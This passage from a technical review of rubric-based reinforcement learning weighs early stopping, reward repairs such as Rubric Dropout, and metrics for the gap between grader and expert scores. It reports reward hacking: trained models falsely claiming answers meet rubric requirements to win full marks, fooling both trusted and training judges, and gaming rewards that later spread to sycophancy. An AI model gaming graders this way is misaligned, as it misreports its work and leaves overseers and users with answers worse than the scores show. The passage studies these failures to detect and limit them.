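Choosing a checkpoint after the run would have recovered all of these points, so stopping early would have saved only compute. The weak medical run used 16 processors for about a day and a half, or about 24 processor-days. Stopping at step 200 of 475 would have saved roughly 14 processor-days if every step took equally long.

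Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run per configuration, so the peak might come at a different step if they repeated the training. Their two measures also peaked at different steps in the weak medical run, HealthBench at step 200 and the panel score at about step 250. Choosing step 250 would have lowered the HealthBench score by only 0.2 points.

### Stopping compared with repairing the reward

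Yang and colleagues found much larger losses, also using GPT-4o mini as the training grader. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science prompts. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to benchmark questions that did not appear in training. The benchmarks were the 1,000 medical prompts in HealthBench-Hard and 368 scientific research questions from ResearchQA.

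For the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's medical score peaked at 31.2 near step 240 and averaged 28.2 over steps 400 to 600. The science score peaked at 67.5 near step 200 and ended at about 46, a loss of more than 21 points. The science run of Mahmoud and colleagues, which used the same training grader, lost half a point. The experiments differed in the model, learning rate, judge and evaluation rubrics, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible. Late in the 8-billion-parameter model's science run, every answer reached the length limit and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which may have contributed to the larger loss.

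Yang and colleagues proposed a fix called Rubric Dropout. At each training step, it removes a random share of the criteria from each rubric, always leaving at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All sixteen answers to a prompt are graded on the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A model might learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary because the grader accepts this as "well-organized". With dropout, the summary gets no credit for organization on steps that leave out that criterion.

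The effect on the reward is easiest to see before GRPO divides by the spread of the group. Let $\delta_k$ be an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. The answer's lead over its group is then $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the lead has mean and variance

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

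Dropout shrinks every answer's average lead by the same factor, and dividing by the spread removes that factor. Dropout therefore favours the same answers on average, but it adds noise, especially when a lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. With $f = 0.5$, a 5-point lead from a single criterion becomes either 5 or 0, with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. A 5-point lead from five one-point criteria has the same average but a standard deviation of only 1.1. Yang and colleagues present this as the intuition behind the method, not as an established explanation of its results.

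They tried dropping about 30% and about 50% of the criteria. The next table compares ordinary training with whichever of the two rates did better in each column. "Best" is the highest score in the run and "late" is the average score over steps 400 to 600, both from the stronger judge.

| Subject and model size | Ordinary, best | Ordinary, late | Dropout, late | Dropout, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
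| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 28.8 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 20.1 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 63.4 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 | 53.6 |

In all six cases, the best checkpoint of the ordinary run scored higher than the dropout run did late in training. Dropout prevented between a fifth and two-thirds of the late loss, while a perfectly timed stop would have prevented all of it. Combining dropout with a stop at the peak would have added another 0.2 to 3.3 points. This comparison favours dropout because it takes the better of two runs.

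A wider set of experiments on the 8-billion-parameter medical model had similar results. Yang and colleagues tried five dropout rates from 20% to 60%, and POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ. The best checkpoints, including the one from ordinary training, all scored between 30.6 and 31.5, so the choice of method would have made little difference to a developer who always stopped at the best checkpoint. The late averages ranged from 27.0 for POW3R to 30.1 for 50% dropout.

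Nobody finds the peak that reliably, however. The peak score was the highest of about thirty evaluations, so it probably overstates that checkpoint's quality, whereas each late figure is an average of about eleven evaluations. A developer could also identify the peak only after the score had started to fall, and only by running the stronger judge at every evaluation. Dropout requires no extra grading or decision about timing, and it mainly reduces the loss from stopping late. In the 8-billion-parameter science runs, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak to step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout, so a developer who shipped the final checkpoint would still have lost far more than dropout saved.

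Yang and colleagues have some evidence that dropout does more than slow training down. If that were all it did, a dropout run at step 600 would resemble an ordinary run at an earlier step. But when they extended the ordinary and 50% dropout runs to two full passes through the data, the difference between them persisted. The dropout run also scored higher than the ordinary run at the same rate of false credit. When the training grader gave false credit on 40% of the medical criteria, the dropout run scored 31.3 and the ordinary run 28.5. In science, at a rate of 35%, the scores were 52.5 and 50.8.

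Chance differences between runs are a bigger problem for the medical results. Yang and colleagues repeated the 50% dropout run only for the 4-billion-parameter medical model. One run averaged 26.2 late in training, which is the figure in the table. The other averaged 23.1, no better than the 23.2 from ordinary training. The largest medical gain from dropout may therefore be due to chance. The late decline in science is better supported, since the ordinary runs lost 16 to 22 points at all three model sizes.

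### Falls that the grader score shows, and falls that it hides

In some runs, the grader score itself falls. The small run in *Autorubric* averaged 79.5 on its validation prompts at step 25 and 62.9 at step 45, so choosing the earlier checkpoint was worth almost 17 points. The developers could have noticed the decline without expert grades, because the training score also fell, from 82.5 in the third epoch to 69.8 in the fifth. They chose step 25 using those same validation prompts, so 79.5 may be slightly too high.

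A falling grader score can also overstate how much a model has worsened. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes training an image model to show a person wearing a chosen garment. With a rubric as the reward, the score peaked around step 40 and later collapsed. The paper reports results from step 60, before the worst of the decline. The grader marked 3% of the rubric items as failed at the peak and 19% by the end of the run. The paper argues that the grader was giving different verdicts on images of similar quality. If so, part of the apparent decline came from the grader, and stopping before the decline would have gained less than the drop in score suggests.

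A fall is more dangerous when the grader's score doesn't show it. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for rubric-based training on science questions. In one, the model imitated complete answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric. In the other, it wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the training grader gave the first model 83.0 out of 100 and the second 89.4.

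Many of the first model's answers only claimed to meet the requirements. One answer to a physics problem stated that it was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric criteria, and it received full marks without supplying the derivation. Wang and colleagues had the same grader mark suspicious answers again, this time ignoring such claims and quoting the text that supported each verdict on content. The first model's score dropped 43 points to 40.4, while the second's fell only from 89.4 to 88.9, even though both runs used the same grader and rubrics. How much the first run lost by missing the right stopping point depends on how well an earlier checkpoint would have scored under the stricter marking, so the 43-point drop doesn't measure that loss.

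By step 600, the first model was also getting little guidance from the rubric. For 41% of prompts, all eight answers received full rubric credit, so GRPO had no differences in rubric score to learn from. Stopping earlier would at least have saved compute that was producing little, whether or not it improved quality.

Even a trusted score for every checkpoint may not identify one best stopping point. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tracked several benchmarks during training. Rewards based on checkable answers often produced early gains that later levelled off or reversed, while gains from rubric rewards usually lasted longer. No single final model had all the gains, and the paper suggests merging models or distilling several into one. A developer who can ship only one checkpoint may have to give up some performance on one task to keep it on another.

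### When no stop beats the starting model

Stopping can't help when the untrained model is the best candidate, as it was on the physician-written criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. In three retrained medical runs, the average score on these criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and to 23.8 by the end. More than 60% of the decline had happened by step 50, and no stopping rule could have avoided that part because checkpoints were 50 steps apart.

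The repair in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups a rubric's criteria into two to five dimensions. An answer earns credit for a dimension only if it meets all its criteria and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. This stops a model from making up for a missed emergency referral with easy points for general advice. With the repaired reward, the score on the physicians' criteria was 50.3 at step 50 and 35.3 at the end. It was still 20 points below the starting model, so on this measure alone the best decision was not to train.

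But the starting model was also less complete. It scored 26.6 on the kind of criteria that training optimized, while the model trained with the repaired reward scored 35.0. A strong KL penalty, which has some of the effect of a short run, allows a fairer comparison between the two rewards, because both then raised this score to 28.4. For that same modest gain in completeness, the model trained with the repaired reward scored 53.6 on the physicians' criteria, and the one trained with the ordinary reward scored 49.3. The starting model scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria, but on a larger set of prompts.

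Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers from RubricHub, with no reinforcement learning, did even better on the physicians' criteria, raising the score from 54.1 to 66.3. But the fine-tuned model did worse on some other tasks. Its score on a test of graduate-level science questions, for example, fell from 41.1 to 36.0.

The strongest case for repairing the reward comes from *Eat Your Precision*. GPT-5.4 compared the trained model's medical answers with the starting model's, without seeing a rubric. With the ordinary reward, the trained model's win rate fell throughout training and ended at 3.1%. By this measure, the best time to stop was before the first step, when the model would have been compared with itself and could have done no better than an even split.

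The repaired reward is the harmonic mean of rubric coverage and precision, where precision is the share of sentences that are factually correct and necessary to meet the rubric. High coverage therefore can't make up for very low precision. Training with this reward produced a win rate of 68.0% and kept about three-quarters of the ordinary reward's gain in coverage. The answers averaged about 3,500 characters, compared with 9,200 for the ordinary reward and 2,400 for the starting model.

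## How should a gain in reward be weighed against a loss of agreement?

As training goes on, the grader score usually rises and the grader's agreement with experts usually falls. A developer who wants better answers needs the expert score, which is the grader score minus the gap between the two scores. The developer doesn't need an exchange rate between reward and agreement, such as one point of agreement for every three points of reward, because agreement is a property of the grader and users receive only the answers.

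### The trade-off is with the gap

The gap is the grader score minus the expert score, so between any two checkpoints

$$\Delta\,\text{expert score} = \Delta\,\text{grader score} - \Delta\,\text{gap}$$

Training helps as long as the grader score rises by more than the gap does. The invented checkpoints below illustrate this. The first three come from one run, in order, and the fourth from another run of the same model. The letters are the four cells from earlier: a for criteria that both grader and expert pass, b for false credit, c for withheld credit and d for criteria that both fail.

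| Checkpoint | a | b | c | d | Grader score | Expert score | Gap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .40 | .05 | .05 | .50 | .45 | .45 | .00 | .90 |
| 2 | .55 | .13 | .03 | .29 | .68 | .58 | .10 | .84 |
| 3 | .52 | .28 | .02 | .18 | .80 | .54 | .26 | .70 |
| 4 | .40 | .10 | .00 | .50 | .50 | .40 | .10 | .90 |

From checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2, the grader score rises 23 points and the gap grows by 10, so the expert score rises 13 points even though agreement drops. From checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 3, the grader score rises another 12 points, but the gap grows by 16, so the expert score falls 4 points. A developer who insisted on 85% agreement would reject checkpoint 2, the best of the four, and go back to checkpoint 1.

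Checkpoint 4 has the opposite problem. Its agreement is 90%, the same as checkpoint 1's, but its expert score is 5 points lower. Compared with checkpoint 1, its answers have lost 5 points of good content that the grader never credited and gained 5 points of false credit. These changes cancel out, so the agreement is the same.

The expert score can differ from the grader score by as much as the rate of disagreement, so the grader score and the agreement alone would only place checkpoint 2's expert score between .52 and .84. But measuring agreement already requires expert verdicts, and the expert score is the average of those verdicts, so computing it requires no additional ones.

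The identity holds only if both scores use the same criterion weights and the same answers. If the grader score comes from the training prompts and the expert score from a separate test set, the gap between the scores also reflects differences between the prompts.

### Four decision rules

A developer could apply at least four rules to these measurements to choose among the four checkpoints. Each rule's choice is given below, assuming for now that the expert grades contain no sampling error.

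| Rule | Choice | Expert score of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expert score | 2 | .58 |
| Highest grader score with agreement of at least .85 | 4 | .40 |
| Highest value of expert score minus half the gap | 2 | .58 |
| Highest lower confidence bound on the expert score, all measured equally well | 2 | .58 |

The agreement floor selects the worst checkpoint on the list. Checkpoints 1 and 4 both pass, and checkpoint 4 has the higher grader score because of its false credit. A floor of .80 would have selected checkpoint 2, and a floor of .70 would have selected checkpoint 3. The selection therefore depends on where the developer sets the floor, and the developer has no principled way to set it.

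The published evidence on agreement floors is about choosing graders, a different decision with the same difficulty. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks with up to twelve different graders and scored the results with three frontier models. One rule they tested after the fact picks the cheapest grader with an accuracy of at least 0.80 against a frontier model. On average it captured 82% of the improvement available from the best grader, but only 46% on their mixed set of medical tasks. Two graders had nearly the same agreement on the hard medical tasks, with an F1 of about 0.76. Training with one of them, Gemma 4 26B, produced one of the best 8-billion-parameter models, but training with the other, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model itself, produced a model that scored lower than before training.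 Very low agreement was still a warning sign, so a floor may be useful for excluding very poor graders.

The fourth rule picks the checkpoint with the highest lower confidence bound. It comes from research on choosing policies from logged data, where *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) describes it as the standard form of pessimism under uncertainty. Suppose each estimate $\hat e_i$ has a margin of error $r_i$, so that its lower bound is $\hat e_i - r_i$. If all the margins hold, the chosen checkpoint's true score is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of the checkpoint with the best true score. That bound is at least the best true score minus $2r^*$, where $r^*$ is the best checkpoint's margin, so the regret is at most $2r^*$. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves a result of this kind for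 a wide class of objectives. Under the highest-estimate rule, the regret is at most $r^*$ plus the margin of the chosen checkpoint, which could be the one with the fewest grades.

This protection can make the rule reject a better checkpoint because experts graded too few of its answers. Suppose they graded about 225 answers from each of checkpoints 1, 3 and 4 (standard error .02) but only 25 from checkpoint 2 (standard error .06). The one-sided 95% lower bounds for checkpoints 1 to 4 are then .42, .48, .51 and .37, so the rule selects checkpoint 3 over checkpoint 2 and loses 4 points.

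The two papers that compare the rules directly both favour the plain estimate. *Depth or Description?* (2026) tested policies that decide what information to gather next. Choosing by the lower bound lost 0.25 in value in one setting and 0.10 in another, because the margins were wider for more complex policies and so favoured simpler ones. Replaying every candidate on the same validation cases and taking the highest average never did worse, with a regret of at most 0.003. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) also found that the plain estimate did better on average over problems drawn from a known distribution. Neither result contradicts the lower bound's guarantee, which is about the worst case. But if experts grade the same number of answers to the same prompts at every checkpoint, the margins will be similar and the two rules will nearly always pick the same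 checkpoint. The lower bound is worth using when some checkpoints have far fewer grades than others.

### Should false credit count twice?

The remaining rule subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ times the gap. Since the gap is itself a difference of the two scores, the rule can be rewritten as

$$e - \lambda(g - e) = (1+\lambda)\,e - \lambda\,g$$

where $e$ is the expert score and $g$ the grader score. So the grader score counts against the checkpoint. In the example, checkpoint 2 stays on top until $\lambda$ exceeds 1.3, and then checkpoint 1 overtakes it. In general the penalty reverses a choice when the better checkpoint's lead is smaller than $\lambda$ times its extra gap.

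The argument against the penalty is that it counts the same fault twice. The expert has already failed the criteria in cell b, so they add nothing to $e$. If two checkpoints both score .58 with experts but .60 and .68 with the grader, users have no obvious reason to care about the difference. In gold-reward experiments, some models of equal quality had different gaps because one run had a KL penalty, so a rule that penalizes the gap can reject a model for how it was trained.

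The argument for the penalty is that experts grade only a sample. A model that earns a lot of false credit has learned habits that persuade the grader without satisfying the criterion, and those habits may do harm on prompts that no expert saw. Some evidence suggests that exploiting one reward carries over to other tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to game coding rewards, and its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing had rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) follows up an Anthropic experiment in which models that discovered reward hacks in coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated ways.

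These results come from a very different setting than a rubric grader that passes a vague sentence. Gaming a coding test is usually a distinct strategy, whereas much of the false credit from a rubric grader goes to answers that cover half of what a criterion requires. We don't yet know whether a model that earns such credit also becomes worse in other ways, and nobody has estimated a value of $\lambda$ from data.

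The expert score leaves out one harm of false credit, its effect on further training. Fan and Yoon (2026) show in *MetaRubric* that a single false award can turn a penalized answer into a reinforced one. Suppose four answers to a prompt deserve .6, .5, .5 and .4. GRPO compares each with the average of .5, so the last answer is .1 below average and becomes less likely. If the grader wrongly gives that answer another .2, the average rises to .55, and the worst answer is now .05 above average, level with the best one. This is a reason to consider false credit when deciding whether to continue a run, but not when choosing which saved checkpoint has the best answers.

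A developer who uses a penalty should apply it to the signed gap (the grader's score minus the experts'), not its absolute size. Experts and models often differ in strictness from the start, and in either direction. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a physician panel scored the same medical answers about 7 points higher than model judges did. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) also found models stricter than experts, but in *ResearchQA* (2025) a model marked 26.0% of rubric items as completely covered, while experts marked only 12.3%. With a signed penalty, a constant offset shifts every checkpoint's value equally and doesn't change their ranking. With an absolute penalty, if the grader starts 7 points too strict, the first 7 points of false credit would raise a checkpoint's value by shrinking the gap from −7 to zero.

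The double-counting objection is the stronger argument when experts have graded many varied prompts. With a small sample, two checkpoints' expert scores may be too close to tell apart. It is then sensible to prefer the checkpoint with less false credit, which is roughly the effect of a small $\lambda$.

### Weighting by severity

So far, every false credit has counted the same. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model's answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives it credit. This error is much less serious than giving credit for a wrong dose.

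*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. It counts both leaving out an appropriate action and recommending an inappropriate one as harms. Suppose that in 100 verdicts, a first checkpoint has 12 mild false credits and one severe one, and a second has 20 mild ones. The weighted totals are 36 and 20, so the second looks better despite having more false credits. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the totals would be 16 and 20, and the first would look better. The benchmark's weights were chosen by searching for values that kept its model rankings stable, so they aren't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

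Large weights also make the total noisy. If severe false credits occur once per 100 verdicts on average, a given hundred will often contain none or two, and either count shifts the total by 24. Ordinary variation in the 12 mild false credits shifts it by only about 3 or 4. A small expert sample would therefore rank checkpoints mostly by how many severe cases it happened to include.

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) avoids weights by rating each answer according to its worst fault, on the grounds that severity levels can be ranked but not added. A developer can then compare checkpoints by the share of answers whose worst fault is severe. Rating a whole checkpoint by its single worst fault would be useless, because nearly every checkpoint will have at least one severe fault among thousands of answers.

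Experts also need a common standard for what counts as severe. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) provides a practical test, which it used to grade errors in clinical notes. An error is critical if a competent doctor reading the note would plausibly do something different because of it, or if it removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. An assessor who is unsure between two grades chooses the lower one.

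Most of this belongs in the expert score and needs no separate penalty. If experts weight the criteria by severity, the identity still holds with the new weights, and a dangerous omission lowers $e$ directly. The exception is harm that no criterion addresses, such as a wrong dose when the rubric covers only the name of the drug.

Severity weights seem to help less in the reward itself than in choosing a checkpoint. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of critical criteria, dropped formatting criteria and penalized needless tests. The model trained with these changes scored 25.3 on physician-written criteria, compared with 26.0 for the original weights. During training, the model can still make up for a missed critical criterion by meeting enough easy ones. When a developer uses the weights only to choose among finished checkpoints, the model is no longer being optimized against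 them.

### The exploitation rate

The size of the gap reflects everything the grader has got wrong so far. For deciding whether more training is worthwhile, a developer would rather know about the most recent gains. Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate for this purpose. It looks at the criteria that the grader passes at the current checkpoint but failed at the previous one, 25 steps earlier, and asks what share of them all three panel models reject:

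$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sum runs over all prompts and criteria. $N_t$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. Because a single dissenting panel model makes $J_t$ zero, the rate probably understates the share of new credit that is wrong.

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% during the medical run and from 63% to 75% during the science run. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medical runs with two larger models and the weak grader, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the increase isn't limited to small models.

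The exploitation rate responds much faster than the overall share of false credit. Suppose the grader credits 50 points of criteria, of which 5 are false, and further training adds 5 points at an exploitation rate of 65%. The false share of all credit rises only from 10% to 15%, although most of the new credit is false. The rate is therefore close to a marginal value. Ten points of new credit contain up to 6.1 points of real improvement at a rate of 39%, but at most 3.5 at a rate of 65%. The panel's score in the weak medical run slowed accordingly, gaining 8.6 points in the first 100 steps, 3.3 in the next 100 and 0.5 in the 100 after that, then losing 0.5 between steps 300 and 400.

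However, a model can still be improving when its exploitation rate is above 50%. The science run started at 63%, and its panel score still rose by about 5 points over the first 200 steps. Even if two-thirds of new credit is false, the other third is real, and the expert score falls only if the model loses more than that elsewhere. The exploitation rate doesn't count those losses, so a model that gains 3.5 points of real credit and forgets 5 points of what it used to get right has the same rate as if it had forgotten nothing.

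The calculation also misses credit that was once deserved but no longer is. If an answer used to include the required advice and now only alludes to it, and the grader passes both versions, the criterion isn't newly credited and so isn't counted. Fan and Yoon's experiments suggest that this could happen often. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had a stronger model delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o mini still passed the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Deleting generic statements instead left 93.1% and 95.0% of the awards in place, so the graders did respond to the missing content, but far too weakly.

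Random grading errors can also inflate the exploitation rate. Suppose a model has stopped changing, and its answers fail 60% of the criteria and meet the other 40%. The grader, making errors at random, passes 10% of the failed criteria and 95% of the met ones. From one checkpoint to the next, 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.4% of all criteria become newly credited by mistake, and 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 1.9% become newly credited correctly. The exploitation rate is then 5.4/7.3, or 74%, even though the model hasn't changed. Real runs are less extreme, since fresh answers to the same prompt also gain and lose real content, and the flat rate under the strong grader suggests that random errors don't dominate. But part of the rise under the weak grader could come from learning slowing down, with random errors making up more of the new credit. Reporting the amounts of new and lost credit alongside the rate would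 help to distinguish this effect from a real increase in exploitation.

### What should experts score?

Everything above measures quality by the expert's verdicts on the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader shows the risk of doing so. The frontier models mostly preferred the trained model when they judged with the rubric and the starting model when they judged without it. On the 432 prompts where neither method gave a tie, the two methods disagreed 312 times, and in 304 of those cases the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

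Agreement on rubric criteria can't register this loss. The judges' ratings on a seven-point scale suggest what went wrong:

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on the absence of errors or unwanted content. After training, the model met far more criteria of the first kind and slightly fewer of the second, and its answers were nearly three times as long. In a medical coding example from *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an answer met all four criteria even though its principal diagnosis was a code that the rules don't allow in that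 position, because the rubric only required the code to appear. *When Rubrics Fail* (a medical paper, unrelated to the image-model experiment of the same name) found that rubrics were especially poor at detecting wrong dosages and thresholds, although clinicians were unanimous about some of these errors.

The apparent size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. The rubric-free judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment had to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. A developer who cares less about length could write a different prompt and get a smaller reversal. The rubric also affects the result. On HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on the absence of faults, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

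Some other subjects show no reversal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports rubric-free comparisons with two judges in four subjects. The figures are the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the starting model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

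In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, but in science they reached opposite conclusions about the same models. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), rubric-free judges also confirmed the gains from rubric-based training, on a task that involved retrieving documents. Those judges had a reference answer and rated correctness, completeness and relevance, with no mention of length.

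A rubric-free model judge is therefore not a reliable check on the training grader. In *Recursive Reward Improvement*, between 12% and 24% of the cases that rubric-blind comparisons flagged as reward failures were not failures, because the answer those comparisons preferred wasn't better. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which the trained model learned to fool both the trusted judge and the training grader. When that happens, the gap between their scores stays small even though both scores are wrong. These are good reasons to spend scarce expert time on overall judgments, where models are hardest to trust, and to rely more on strong models for individual criteria.

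Some direct evidence suggests that experts do better with overall comparisons than with rubrics. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers evaluated answers to 30 legal tasks, both by rubric and by choosing the better of two answers. The researchers had produced the answers at three intended levels of quality. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the lawyers' choices and 0.150 for their rubric scores. The result partly reflects how the researchers constructed the three levels, and a difference between neighbouring checkpoints would be much subtler.

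Overall judgments vary more between experts, though. In *EuroExec* (2026), business experts ranked models' answers directly and also checked them against a list of requirements. The rank correlation between experts was 0.34 for direct rankings and 0.43 for checklist results. A developer who switches entirely to overall judgments may therefore need more experts per answer, and also loses the checklist verdicts that show where the grader is wrong.

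If experts give each answer an overall grade on the same scale as the rubric score, as well as a verdict on every criterion, the identity can be extended to separate the two kinds of error:

$$\Delta\,\text{overall grade} = \Delta\,\text{grader score} - \Delta\,\text{grader error} - \Delta\,\text{rubric error}$$

Grader error is the gap as defined so far. Rubric error is the expert's rubric score minus the expert's overall grade. In the strong medical run, the panel's rubric score rose by 13.5 points, while its overall rating fell by the equivalent of 17 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Rubric error therefore grew by about 30 points, though the two scales are only roughly comparable. A better grader would not have prevented any of that increase, and using the rubric score to stop earlier would have avoided it only by accident.

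## What threshold or pattern should halt a run?

The safest reason to halt a run is a drop in the expert score too large to be grading noise. Alarms based only on the gap between the grader's score and the expert score can halt runs that are still improving. Rules that count how often the expert score drops, but ignore the size of the drops, raise false alarms on most flat runs. No published rule has a good enough record on real runs to end one automatically, so an alarm should first prompt a new round of expert grading.

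These rules use readings taken during the run instead of a stopping point set in advance from theory. A reading is one batch of expert grades on one checkpoint's outputs.

### Limits on the gap

The simplest rule halts training when the gap exceeds a fixed limit, such as 10 points. But part of the gap was there before training began, because some graders are more lenient than experts from the start. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with the majority verdict of their stand-in panel on the starting model's answers. Subtracting withheld credit from false credit gives these gaps, in points:

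| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.5 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.1 | 29.5 |

A 10-point limit on the gap would have halted the science run with GPT-4o mini before its first step, although the panel's score later rose by 5.5 points in that run. A 20-point limit would have let that run start, but in medicine the same grader's gap could then have grown by more than 16 points before triggering a halt.

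The usual remedy is to subtract the first reading and set the limit on the change. Mahmoud and colleagues subtract the first reading when they plot their exploitation rate. A 10-point limit on the change would have flagged both runs with the weak grader and neither with the strong one. A fixed limit of 60% would have flagged the science run with the weak grader at its first reading. But these are only four runs, and it is easy to find a good limit after seeing the results.

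When the limit is on the change from the first reading, any error in that reading affects every later comparison. If all readings have the same standard error, the change between two of them has a standard error 1.41 times as large. Grading four times as many answers from the starting model reduces this factor to 1.12.

Even a perfectly measured increase in the gap doesn't prove that training is doing harm, because in the earlier example of four checkpoints, the best one had a larger gap than the first. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm for a deployed model should detect harmful changes and ignore benign ones. For a training run, the harmful change is a fall in the expert score. It is therefore reasonable to look more closely at a run when the gap exceeds a set limit, but that alone is a poor reason to end the run.

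### Requiring a second signal

A developer can make a gap limit more reliable by also requiring evidence of a specific bad habit. Wang, Hao and colleagues used such a rule to identify when reward hacking began in CHERRL, their controlled environment for studying it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward equal to a grader's ordinary rubric score, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a fixed format, blessing phrases and self-praise.

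Their two signals are the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of the highest-scoring answers that contain the feature. They average each signal over five steps and count hacking as starting at the first step where both averages reach their limits. To avoid depending on one choice of limits, they tried three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). The official onset is the most common starting step across the 12 pairs of limits, with ties going to the earliest.

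| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 |
| Medical answers | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 |
| Medical answers | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

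In two other runs, the model never exploited the bonus. Halting all eight at step 200 would have been 84 to 132 steps too late for three, at least 101 steps too early for another three, and unnecessary for the last two. Hacking tended to begin sooner when the rewarded feature was already correlated with good answers early in training, probably because training reinforced both together. It also began sooner with a larger bonus. When the bonus rewarded particular words in medical answers, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to 91 to 70.

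Earlier runs of the same setup don't reliably show when to stop either. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) repeated reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks and recorded when at least half of a model's answers were hacks. For a typical setup, the median onset in five runs differed from the median in five further runs by about 24%. Both medians are noisy with so few runs, but a developer who sets a fixed step count from past runs will have the same trouble.

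The two-signal rule needs changes before it can halt a live run. Its five-step average includes two future steps, so a live alarm would come at least two steps later. The rule also requires knowing which habit to count. Wang and colleagues knew because they had planted it. In an ordinary run, experts could read answers that the grader wrongly passed and name a suspicious habit, which a program could then easily count in every output. A detector that reads the training logs might also find candidate habits.

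Quality also does not necessarily peak when hacking starts. On a medical benchmark, the starting model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any bonus scored 47.4. The model that learned to use the rewarded words finished at 44.4, still above the starting score, while the one that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1.

### Counting successive falls

A rule that uses the expert score directly avoids this problem. The simplest version compares each score with the previous one. A drop adds 1 to a count, and anything else resets the count to zero. When the count reaches $k$, the developer halts the run and keeps the best checkpoint so far.

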